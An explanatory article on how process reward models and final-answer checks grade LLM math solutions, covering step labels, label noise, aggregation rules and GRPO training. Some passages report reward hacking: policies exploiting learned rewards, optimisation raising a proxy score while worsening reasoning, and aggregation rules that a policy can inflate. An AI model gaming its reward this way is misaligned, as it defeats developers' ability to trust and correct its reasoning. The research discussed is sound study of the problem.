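# When Process Reward Models Disagree with Final-Answer Checks

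## Step scores, answer checks and the ways they can disagree

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a written solution. A final-answer check is a hand-written rule that compares only the last line of a solution with a known answer. Developers of large language models use both to grade solutions to mathematics problems, either to pick the best of several attempts or to train the model that writes them. The two methods can give opposite results for the same solution. The developer then has to decide which one to trust, and in training that decision affects what the model learns to write.

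### One problem, four solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their work with a problem short enough to grade by hand. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The answer is 14, since the denominator is then 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, and 14/35 = 2/5.

The four solutions below are invented, as are the scores in brackets, which show what a PRM might plausibly return. A step is one unit of the working, usually a line or a sentence, and the PRM scores it given the question and the steps so far.

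| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product of scores | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 (0.98) | 5x = 6x − 14 (0.97) | x = 14 (0.96) | 0.91 | accepts |
| B | The fraction has the form 2k/5k (0.95) | The problem subtracts 7, so k = 7 (0.10) | 2 × 7 = 14 (0.60) | 0.06 | accepts |
| C | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 (0.98) | 5x = 6x − 7 (0.88) | x = 7 (0.93) | 0.80 | rejects |
| D | 2 + 5 = 7 (0.40) | 3 × 7 = 21 (0.20) | The numerator is 21 (0.10) | 0.01 | rejects |

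Solution A is sound. Solution B reaches the right number through bad reasoning that never uses the phrase "3 times". If the phrase were "4 times", the same reasoning would still give 14, but the right numerator would be 14/3. Solution C makes one mistake when it multiplies out the bracket, writing 7 instead of 14, and the rest follows correctly from that. Solution D makes no sense.

To compare whole solutions, each solution's step scores must be combined into one. The table shows the product of the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues used, which treats the result as the probability that every step is correct. Other methods include taking the lowest step score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the four solutions cover every combination of high or low score and passed or failed answer check.

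| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| High step score | A: sound working, right answer | C: nearly sound working, wrong answer |
| Low step score | B: faulty working, right answer | D: faulty working, wrong answer |

The cell alone does not show which grader erred, because either verdict can be wrong. Suppose solution A ended with the word "fourteen" and the check looked only for digits. A would then be in the same cell as C, but in this case the check would be wrong and the PRM right. Or suppose a solver tried 14, confirmed that it satisfies both conditions, and stopped. That solution is valid because the equation has only one root, but a PRM trained mostly on algebraic derivations might still score it low, which would put it in the same cell as the lucky guess in B.

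A high step score on a rejected answer means that the PRM, the check or the answer key has failed, whereas a low step score on an accepted answer may mean only that the two graders measure different things. To see why, suppose both graders were perfect, so that the PRM scored a step high exactly when the step was correct, and the check accepted all right answers and no others. No solution with a high step score would then have its answer rejected, because a wrong answer requires at least one wrong step, even if that is only the final step stating the answer. Solutions like B would still occur, because bad reasoning can end at the right number.

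This argument holds only if a step score means "this step is correct". But developers train many PRMs to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Even if a score of 80% is accurate, the final answer will be wrong one time in five.

### Selecting and training with the graders

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a third kind of grader, easy to confuse with the final-answer check. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model that predicts the probability that a solution ends in a correct answer. Its training labels usually come from a final-answer check, but in use it has no answer key and must estimate that probability from the text. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an ORM purely on whether final answers matched. Its predictions agreed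 with human labels of step correctness 85% of the time, but with labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, and each complete solution sampled from it is a rollout. The simplest use of a grader is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Of the four solutions above, A has the highest step score, so the developer would keep it. Without A, the developer would keep C, which has a wrong answer, over B, which has the right one.

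The other use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy so that solutions with a high reward become more likely. When the reward comes from a rule instead of a learned model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A solution gets a fixed reward if its answer passes the check and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical setup for mathematics, in which the policy must put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule can find and compare it.

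Many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of G solutions. Solution i receives a reward r_i, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails its own group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms limit how far the policy moves.

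If solutions A to D form the group and the answer check supplies the reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the sound solution and penalizes the near miss as strongly as the nonsense. It also penalizes C's correct first step because, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, GRPO with an outcome-only reward assigns the same advantage to every step of a rollout.

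Now use the product of step scores as the reward instead. The advantages become about +1.1 for A, −0.9 for B, +0.9 for C and −1.1 for D. B and C have changed places, and training now favours a solution with a wrong answer over one with a right answer. (*DeepSeekMath* itself used step scores in a finer way. It normalised every step's score across the group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point onward.)

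Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a single mistake. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the advantage grows when nearly all the solutions in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 solutions per question. If one of the 16 passes the check, its advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. On a hard problem, the solution that passes may well be a guess like B, and the update then reinforces it almost four times as strongly as in the group of four.

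### Where step supervision came from

Step scores were a response to both weaknesses in that example. Answer checks give credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and they don't show where a failed solution went wrong.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K, grade-school word problems whose answers are all integers, so they could check answers by exact string matching. They trained one policy on its own solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer, and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the two policies' final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively.

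Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% for the answer-trained policy and 11.4% for the imitating one. These figures are noisy. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters must agree on an error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. Still, there are clear cases of a wrong step in a solution with the right answer. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The solution contains the claim that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but its final answer, 12, is correct.

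The same team trained a PRM on human labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. That produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. When the PRM chose among samples from the imitating policy, the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. An ORM did almost as well, at 4.4%, which fits the finding that it had come to resemble a step grader.

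Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, GPT-4, and a harder problem set, MATH. They also collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting PRM, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, picked one with the right answer on 78.2% of the 500 test problems, beating both an ORM and majority voting. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

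They credit this mainly to the precision of the feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed carries little information compared with learning which step failed. They also had a safety motive, since rewarding the steps directly encourages reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding the outcome doesn't specify how the policy should reach it.

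*DeepSeek-R1* used neither outcome nor process reward models for reasoning tasks. It reports two reasons: policies exploited learned rewards in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of compute.

### Neither grader is the truth about reasoning

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which captures what developers want but do not observe, from the proxy reward that training optimises. On this account, proxies can be built from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic checks, so the final-answer check is a proxy too, even though it is a simple rule.

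Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies. But in general, training a model to raise a grader's score can make its reasoning worse, even if the score correlated strongly with good reasoning before training.

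*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) opens by calling the verifier exact in mathematics and code and a proxy nearly everywhere else. At best, it is exact about the final answer, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute even this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They model the check as a noisy channel with a false positive rate for wrong solutions it accepts and a false negative rate for right ones it rejects. A rule that rejects 12/36 when the answer key lists 1/3 produces a false negative. Solution B counts as a false positive if the developer wants sound reasoning, but not if the developer wants only the right numbers.

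The PRM is a more indirect proxy because it is trained to imitate step labels produced by people or programs, so it can inherit their errors and add its own. It is also not fully independent of the answer check. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer while they judged the steps, and the main test of the finished PRM was whether the solutions it picked had the right final answer.

Lightman and colleagues used disagreement to choose which solutions to label. They looked for what they called convincing wrong-answer solutions, which their current PRM rated highly but the answer check rejected, because they reasoned that the PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in each. They acknowledge that answer checking occasionally misgrades a solution. In those cases, the PRM may have been right.

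A second imperfect grader is still useful, because a check's errors can be impossible to detect from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a check that accepts every correct response and possibly some incorrect ones. It proves that the complete training record, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution whether or not the accepted responses include errors. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the two situations apart, so the paper proposes an audit that reveals the true label of some accepted responses. A PRM score is a weaker substitute because it can also be wrong about the response, but it does draw on something other than the check's verdict.

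Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning vary widely. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate answers to college-level science and engineering problems and found a correct outcome with a flawed derivation in 16.98% of responses. Their benchmark keeps only responses on which an automated judge gave inconsistent verdicts across eight trials, which probably raises the figure. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers (6.63%) scored low on a measure that grades the reasoning and ignores the final answer, which the paper interprets as a sign of lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between process and outcome are extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and argues that invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when so many answers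 are possible. In that study, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the reasoning by comparing each solution with a reference solution.

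## What a step score measures

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the name PRM both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the solution will succeed from there. Which kind a developer gets depends on the training labels, and a disagreement with the answer check means something different for each kind.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

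Correctness is harder to define for a step than for an answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. This works up to the first error, but a later step can follow from the line above and still be false, as x = 7 does after solution C's mistake with the bracket. The paper therefore labels prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix is the question plus all the steps so far, and it is correct until the first error and incorrect from then on, so the location of the first error determines every label.

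The chance of success is a different quantity. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

where x is the question and s_1 to s_t are the steps so far. Its value depends on who writes the rest. A strong policy and a weak one can have very different chances from the same prefix, though the prefix is equally correct for both.

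Suppose a policy has just made C's mistake. It may carry on to x = 7, substitute that back into the fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, and return to fix the bracket. If it does so in 60% of continuations, q is 0.6 after the mistake. A PRM output of 0.6 there is an accurate estimate of q, even though the step is wrong.

A step can also be correct but unlikely to lead to a correct answer. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator did successfully in only 0.1% of attempts. The successful solution begins with the observations that 100° is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. A perfect model of correctness would score those lines at 1, while a perfect model of the generator's chance of success would score them at roughly 0.001, because all the difficult choices are still to come.

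When the policy writes the next step, the expected value of q after that step equals its current value, by the law of total probability. Routine steps barely change q, while mistakes tend to lower it and good ideas tend to raise it. Once the solution states its final answer, q is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. So a perfect model of success probability always agrees with the check at the last step, even on a lucky guess like solution B, which a perfect model of correctness would reject.

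A low score may only mean that the problem is hard, whereas a sudden drop suggests an error in the latest step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) therefore classifies each step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of this one.

### Where the labels come from

Step labels come mainly from people, from language models acting as judges, or from sampled continuations. Labels from people and model judges are meant to reflect whether a step is correct, while labels from continuations estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer from that step.

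Even human labels reflect more than whether a step is true. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. All other steps were negative, including true steps that a labeller found unreasonable. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions, so a labeller could disagree up to a quarter of the time and still pass.

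Uesato and colleagues' definition of a mistake, which *AutoPRM* (2024) reuses, mixes the two quantities because it includes any step that the solver would have to undo. Whether a step has to be undone depends on what can come next, not on whether the step is true.

Conventions also differ on gaps in an argument. ProcessBench is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. It counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first unjustified step even if that step is true. The number of times its verifier flagged a step earlier than the ProcessBench annotators did rose from 158 to 379 during training. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in convention may explain most of its performance gap on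 the benchmark, but does not test this directly.

A proof checker also makes errors that no mathematician would. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. Its Lean translation named the relevant lemma in a form the installed library did not accept, so the step was labeled "theorem misapplication".

A judge is a language model that reads the solution and marks each step. This costs much less than hiring annotators, but the judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the labels. The vote agreed with their marks on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

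In that study, PRMs trained on labels from a judge that had been shown the correct answer did better on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on a single check without it, but worse than PRMs trained on the vote. Rahman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to anchoring, in which the judge marked flawed steps correct when the final answer was right and sound steps incorrect when it was wrong. A PRM trained on such labels would disagree with the answer check less often, but its agreement would be weaker evidence about the steps, because some of it would come from the judge having seen the answer.

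Judges are also less consistent when the question is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a different task, answering questions with a search tool, and compares its judge's labels with those of a frontier model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for answer steps and 0.12 for reasoning steps. For each reasoning step, the judge had to decide whether it added "new useful information", which is a vaguer question than whether a line of algebra is right. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, however.

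Monte Carlo labels need only a reference answer, not annotators or a judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give the prefix to a language model called the completer, sample several continuations, and run the answer check on each. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that pass, and a hard label is 1 if at least one passes and 0 otherwise. They trained on hard labels from eight continuations, using two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential", which describe the labels more accurately than "correct" and "incorrect" do.

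The completer can be a different model from the policy whose solutions the PRM later scores. *Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter completer and applied the resulting PRMs to solutions from models with up to 70 billion parameters. The PRMs therefore ranked other models' solutions after training on labels that measured the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer.

### The noise in eight continuations

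If each continuation succeeds independently with probability q, a hard label based on K continuations marks the step correct with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

If the completer repairs a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%, so the step usually gets the label "correct". A right step on a hard problem can usually get the label "wrong". If the completer succeeds from that step only 5% of the time, the chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

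More sampling reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

| Continuations | Chance that the wrong step (q = 0.2) gets the label "correct" | Chance that the right step (q = 0.05) gets the label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 81% |
| 8 | 83% | 66% |
| 16 | 97% | 44% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 4% |

With unlimited sampling, every step from which the completer could ever succeed would count as correct. Wang and colleagues saw the start of this trend when they compared hard labels with their own annotations of 160 steps from GSM8K. The labels' accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and then declined with more, and they attributed the decline to false positives.

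Requiring more successes does not solve the problem either. If a step needs two successes out of eight, the wrong step in the example passes only about 50% of the time, but the right step fails about 94% of the time. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tried stricter cut-offs on three million training examples. Their PRMs got steadily worse as the cut-off rose, so they recommend passing a step that has at least one success.

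That advice is in tension with *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which finds that steps labelled positive despite very few successes behave like mislabelled wrong steps and harm training. Both can be right if some of these steps are correct steps on hard problems and others are mistakes that later steps repaired. Leaving them out avoids mislabelling some of them, which would happen if they all got the same label.

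Soft labels keep more information, but eight samples give only a crude estimate of q, with a standard error of about 0.18 when q is 0.5. Even an exact soft label would be below 1 for many correct steps.

Errors also build up over a solution, because training usually uses only the steps up to the first negative label. If ten correct steps each have a 30% chance of success, each gets a false "wrong" label with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten steps is mislabeled is about 45%.

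The noise is substantial when measured against human labels on harder problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used seven completers to produce hard labels for PRM800K test solutions. The labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%. People marked 73% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, so calling every step correct would match the human labels 73% of the time on a sample with that mix. The 86% in *Math-Shepherd* probably overstates how well the method works, because it came from a small set of grade-school problems and a completer that had trained on similar questions.

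Monte Carlo labels can place the first error too early or too late, depending on the completer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran four completers on ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step, and compared the first step from which no continuation succeeded with the first error that people had marked. On questions the completer rarely solved, the labels tended to place the error too early. On questions that a stronger completer from the Qwen family usually solved, the labels placed it too late because the completer could repair the original mistake, but they were usually close to the true step.

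Both groups propose corrections that make the labels better reflect whether a step is correct. Ding and colleagues divide the success rate from a step by the completer's success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. A correct step with a 5% success rate on a problem the completer solves 5% of the time then scores 1, while a wrong step with a 20% success rate on a problem it solves 80% of the time scores 0.25. They apply this correction only to steps near the located error. Xie and colleagues use a judge to find continuations that succeeded by explicitly revising the step, and count those as failures. Across their seven completers, this raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%, so most of the noise remained.

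One of their examples shows how the noise affects a trained PRM. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101, and the solution treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained with the corrections gave it 35.8. The 88.9 might be defensible as a chance of success, if the completer often corrects the error later. But the first PRM also gave 58.9 to the last line, which states the wrong answer, 484. No continuation can fix the solution after that, so 58.9 is too high both as a chance of success and as a judgment of whether the step is correct.

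### Which labels teach a model to find errors

Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources by training PRMs on each and testing them on ProcessBench. The benchmark draws on four problem sets of increasing difficulty. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a solution with no errors.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
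|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Only the Monte Carlo and judge rows use the same questions and solutions, so only the gap between them isolates the effect of the labels. PRM800K has different solutions, written by a different model, and its labels may also suit a test that people marked. Still, it is less than a third of the size and covers only MATH problems, which makes its lead on the two olympiad-level sets harder to dismiss. (In best-of-8 selection the same three PRMs came out in the reverse order.)

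Monte Carlo labels did best on the easiest set and much worse on the hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them passed only 41% of the error-free solutions, against 97% for the judge-trained PRM. This is consistent with the arithmetic above. On hard problems the completer often fails even when it starts from a good step, so a PRM trained on the resulting labels learns to give low scores to good steps.

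An average F1 can hide this. Ding and colleagues trained a PRM on corrected Monte Carlo labels, and its average F1 of 56.8 was level with that of the PRM800K model. But it passed only 45% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM800K model passed 87%. Two PRMs with nearly the same benchmark score can therefore disagree with an answer check on very different solutions.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained. The PRM trained on this subset clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels. The team later filtered three million examples down to 1.5 million and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that averaged 73.5.

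A step label is more reliable when a judge and Monte Carlo labelling agree on it. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of steps, Monte Carlo labels are right on 65%, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 59% of steps and are right on 88% of those. Independence is a generous assumption, but the two methods tend to fail on wrong steps for opposite reasons. A judge fails when it misses the mistake. Monte Carlo labelling fails when the completer recovers from the mistake and reaches the right answer. A completer that doesn't detect a mistake will often carry it through to a wrong answer, so the step is correctly labelled as wrong.

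A drawback of the filter is that the solutions it discards are not a random sample. It probably removes many correct steps on hard problems, where the judge approves the step but the completer cannot finish the solution. It also removes small mistakes that the judge catches and the completer repairs, and unusual but valid steps that the judge rejects even though the completer can finish the solution from them. In each case one of the two labels was right, and the example might have taught the PRM something it could not learn from easy solutions.

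Some errors will also survive the filter. In the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues, the solver makes a false statement but still reaches the right answer. Continuations from that line would often reach it too, and a lenient judge might treat the error as clumsy wording. Both sources would then wrongly label the step correct.

### From step scores to a solution score

Whether a PRM agrees with the answer check can depend on the aggregation rule, which turns the step scores into one score for the solution. With a cut-off of 0.5, a five-step solution with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.35, 0.96 and 0.94 passes if the rule takes the mean (0.83) but fails if it takes the minimum (0.35).

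| Rule | Solution score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.35 | reject |
| Product | 0.29 | reject |
| Mean | 0.83 | accept |
| Last step | 0.94 | accept |

The right verdict depends on what the 0.35 means. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, the third step is probably wrong, and the high scores after it do not fix the solution. If each score is the probability that the solver will reach the right answer, that probability was 35% at the third step and has since risen to 94%.

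If each correctness score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the solution has no errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines its solution score as this product. The minimum score is an upper limit on this probability, since a solution cannot be more likely to be error-free than its lowest-scoring step.

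The product of the step scores falls as solutions get longer. Thirty steps at 0.98 each give 0.98^30, or about 0.55, and at 35 steps the product drops below 0.5 although no single step looks doubtful. If the solver makes an error in 2% of steps, this drop is correct, because a long solution has more places to go wrong. But a PRM may give 0.98 to steps that are almost certainly fine, and then the product penalises length alone. A five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.6 and four at 0.99 has a product of 0.58, so it would rank above the thirty-step solution. Ranking by the minimum step score would put the thirty-step solution first, at 0.98 against 0.6.

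The choice between these two rules may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues noticed that the product is slightly biased against long solutions, and tried both rules with neutral steps counted either as positive or as negative. All four combinations picked a right answer on 77.4% to 78.2% of 500 problems, a difference of at most four problems.

For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, taking the product or the minimum of the step scores is hard to justify. Suppose a solver works through a hard problem correctly, and its chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and finally 1. The product is about 0.06 and the minimum is 0.3, though the answer is certain to be right. Multiplying these scores counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, and the minimum reflects how hard the problem looked at the start, which is nearly the same for every attempt at it. Zhang and colleagues therefore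 recommend the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on labels from people or judges.

Their reasoning is sound, but their results support it only in part. They report that the last score works significantly better for Monte Carlo PRMs. But in their detailed tables, which cover four PRMs trained in the *Math-Shepherd* manner, the last score gave the best average for only one PRM with a 7-billion-parameter policy and for none with a 72-billion-parameter policy. One possible reason is that these PRMs estimate the chance of success too poorly for the theory to apply. If the last score is unreliable, earlier scores may add useful evidence even when the rule for combining them has no clear meaning.

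The mean suits neither kind of label well. In a twenty-step solution, one step that falls from 1 to 0 lowers the mean by only 0.05, so a fatal error barely changes the score. Developers use the mean anyway, and Xie and colleagues' best-of-8 comparison applied it to most PRMs, the minimum to one and the sum to another. When the scores are used for training, sums and means also let a policy raise its reward without reasoning better.

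The cut-off needs as much care as the rule. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones. Because the large PRM slightly favoured positive labels, they treated a step as wrong once its probability of being negative passed 20%. With a 50% cut-off, the same PRM would have approved more steps.

### When a step model grades the answer

When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest one largely determines the solution's overall score. Zhang and colleagues found that for four widely used PRMs, including the one released with *Math-Shepherd*, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter policy. The final step usually contains the answer, so in those cases the PRM was in effect scoring the answer.

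They attribute this to how developers choose PRMs. Best-of-N tests reward a PRM for picking right answers, regardless of how it scores the reasoning, and developers who optimise for those tests end up with something closer to an ORM. The labels could also explain the pattern, because in a solution with a wrong answer, the chance of success is zero at the final step and cannot be lower at any other step. Even a perfect model of success probability would therefore show this pattern on every wrong answer. Two of the other PRMs, the EurusPRM models, derive their step scores from an ORM trained on labels for whole solutions, so their focus on the answer is also unsurprising.

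A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM on ProcessBench by feeding it each solution in stages and scoring every stage. It averaged 38.9, close to the 40.1 of their much smaller PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and above the 31.5 of the PRM released with *Math-Shepherd*.

The weakness is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. ProcessBench contains 259 of these from Omni-MATH, its hardest set. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM found the error in 14.7% of them, a PRM trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on consensus-filtered labels in 56.0%. When a solution passes the answer check, approval from a PRM like *Math-Shepherd*'s is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

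## High step scores on wrong answers

When an answer check correctly rejects a solution, a high step score means the PRM missed an error or the aggregation rule hid it. PRMs miss errors for several reasons. The solver may make an unjustified assumption and reason consistently from it, so only one line contains an error. The PRM may score a step before the solution reaches the text that would reveal the error, or give too little weight to the question. It may also have learned to give high scores to text that only looks like good mathematics.

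### A wrong maximum with a good score

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a solution to the following problem. For positive numbers w, x, y and z, maximise

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

The policy assumed that all four variables were equal and answered 3/4. The true maximum is (1+√5)/4, or about 0.809. The solution still received a process score of 0.736, while the wrong solutions to that question averaged 0.643. (PROGRS, the training method the paper proposes, uses only the difference of 0.093.)

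The values w = z = 1 and x = y = 2 refute the answer. They give a numerator of 8 and a denominator of 10, so the fraction equals 0.8.

The paper describes the solution as well structured, with plausible inequalities and consistent conditions for equality. The steps below are a reconstruction that fits this description. They use the inequality ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2, with equality when a = b.

| Step | Text | True? | Follows from the earlier steps? |
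|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wx ≤ (w² + x²)/2, xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2 and yz ≤ (y² + z²)/2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | All three are equalities when w = x = y = z | yes | yes |
| 3 | So the maximum occurs when w = x = y = z | no | no |
| 4 | If every variable equals t, the fraction is 3t²/4t² = 3/4 | yes | yes |
| 5 | So the maximum is 3/4 | no | yes |

The reasoning fails at step 3. Adding the inequalities in step 1 shows that the numerator is at most w²/2 + x² + y² + z²/2. This bound is not a fixed multiple of the denominator, because x² and y² count twice as much as w² and z². Making x and y larger than w and z loosens the inequalities but raises the bound relative to the denominator. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the fraction equals its bound of 3/4. At (1, 2, 2, 1), the bound is 9/10 and the fraction is 0.8, which is still more than 3/4.

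Symmetry doesn't justify the assumption either. The variables x and y each appear in two products, while w and z appear in only one, so swapping w and x changes the fraction.

The later steps look fine because they are valid if step 3 is accepted. Step 4 is correct algebra, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Someone who checked each line only against the lines before it would object only to step 3.

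A correct solution begins in almost the same way. For any positive number a,

$$wx \le \tfrac12\left(aw^2+\tfrac{x^2}{a}\right), \qquad yz \le \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{y^2}{a}+az^2\right), \qquad xy \le \tfrac12\left(x^2+y^2\right)$$

Adding these gives w² and z² the coefficient a/2, and x² and y² the coefficient (1 + 1/a)/2. The two coefficients are equal when a = 1 + 1/a, so a = (1+√5)/2. The numerator is then at most (1+√5)/4 times the denominator, with equality when x = y = aw = az. Both solutions use the same tool and state when equality holds, but the wrong one leaves out the argument that makes the bound a fixed multiple of the denominator.

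### Missing premises and inherited errors

PRMs are worse at catching omissions than at catching false statements. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, had GPT-4o insert different kinds of errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. They then measured how well PRMs and people told the good steps from the bad ones, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. Some of the results, including those for two sizes of the Qwen team's PRM, were:

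| Inserted error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement made with confidence | 78.5 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Statement that contradicts known facts | 71.8 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Rule applied where it does not hold | 66.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Missing premise or condition | 57.6 | 60.3 | 81.6 |

People did about as well on missing premises as on misapplied rules. The smaller PRM scored 14 points lower on missing premises than on factual errors, and a model ten times the size scored less than 3 points higher than the smaller one on missing premises. Volunteers who reviewed a tenth of the examples judged about 92% of the edits correct, so the test has some noise, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points between people and PRMs.

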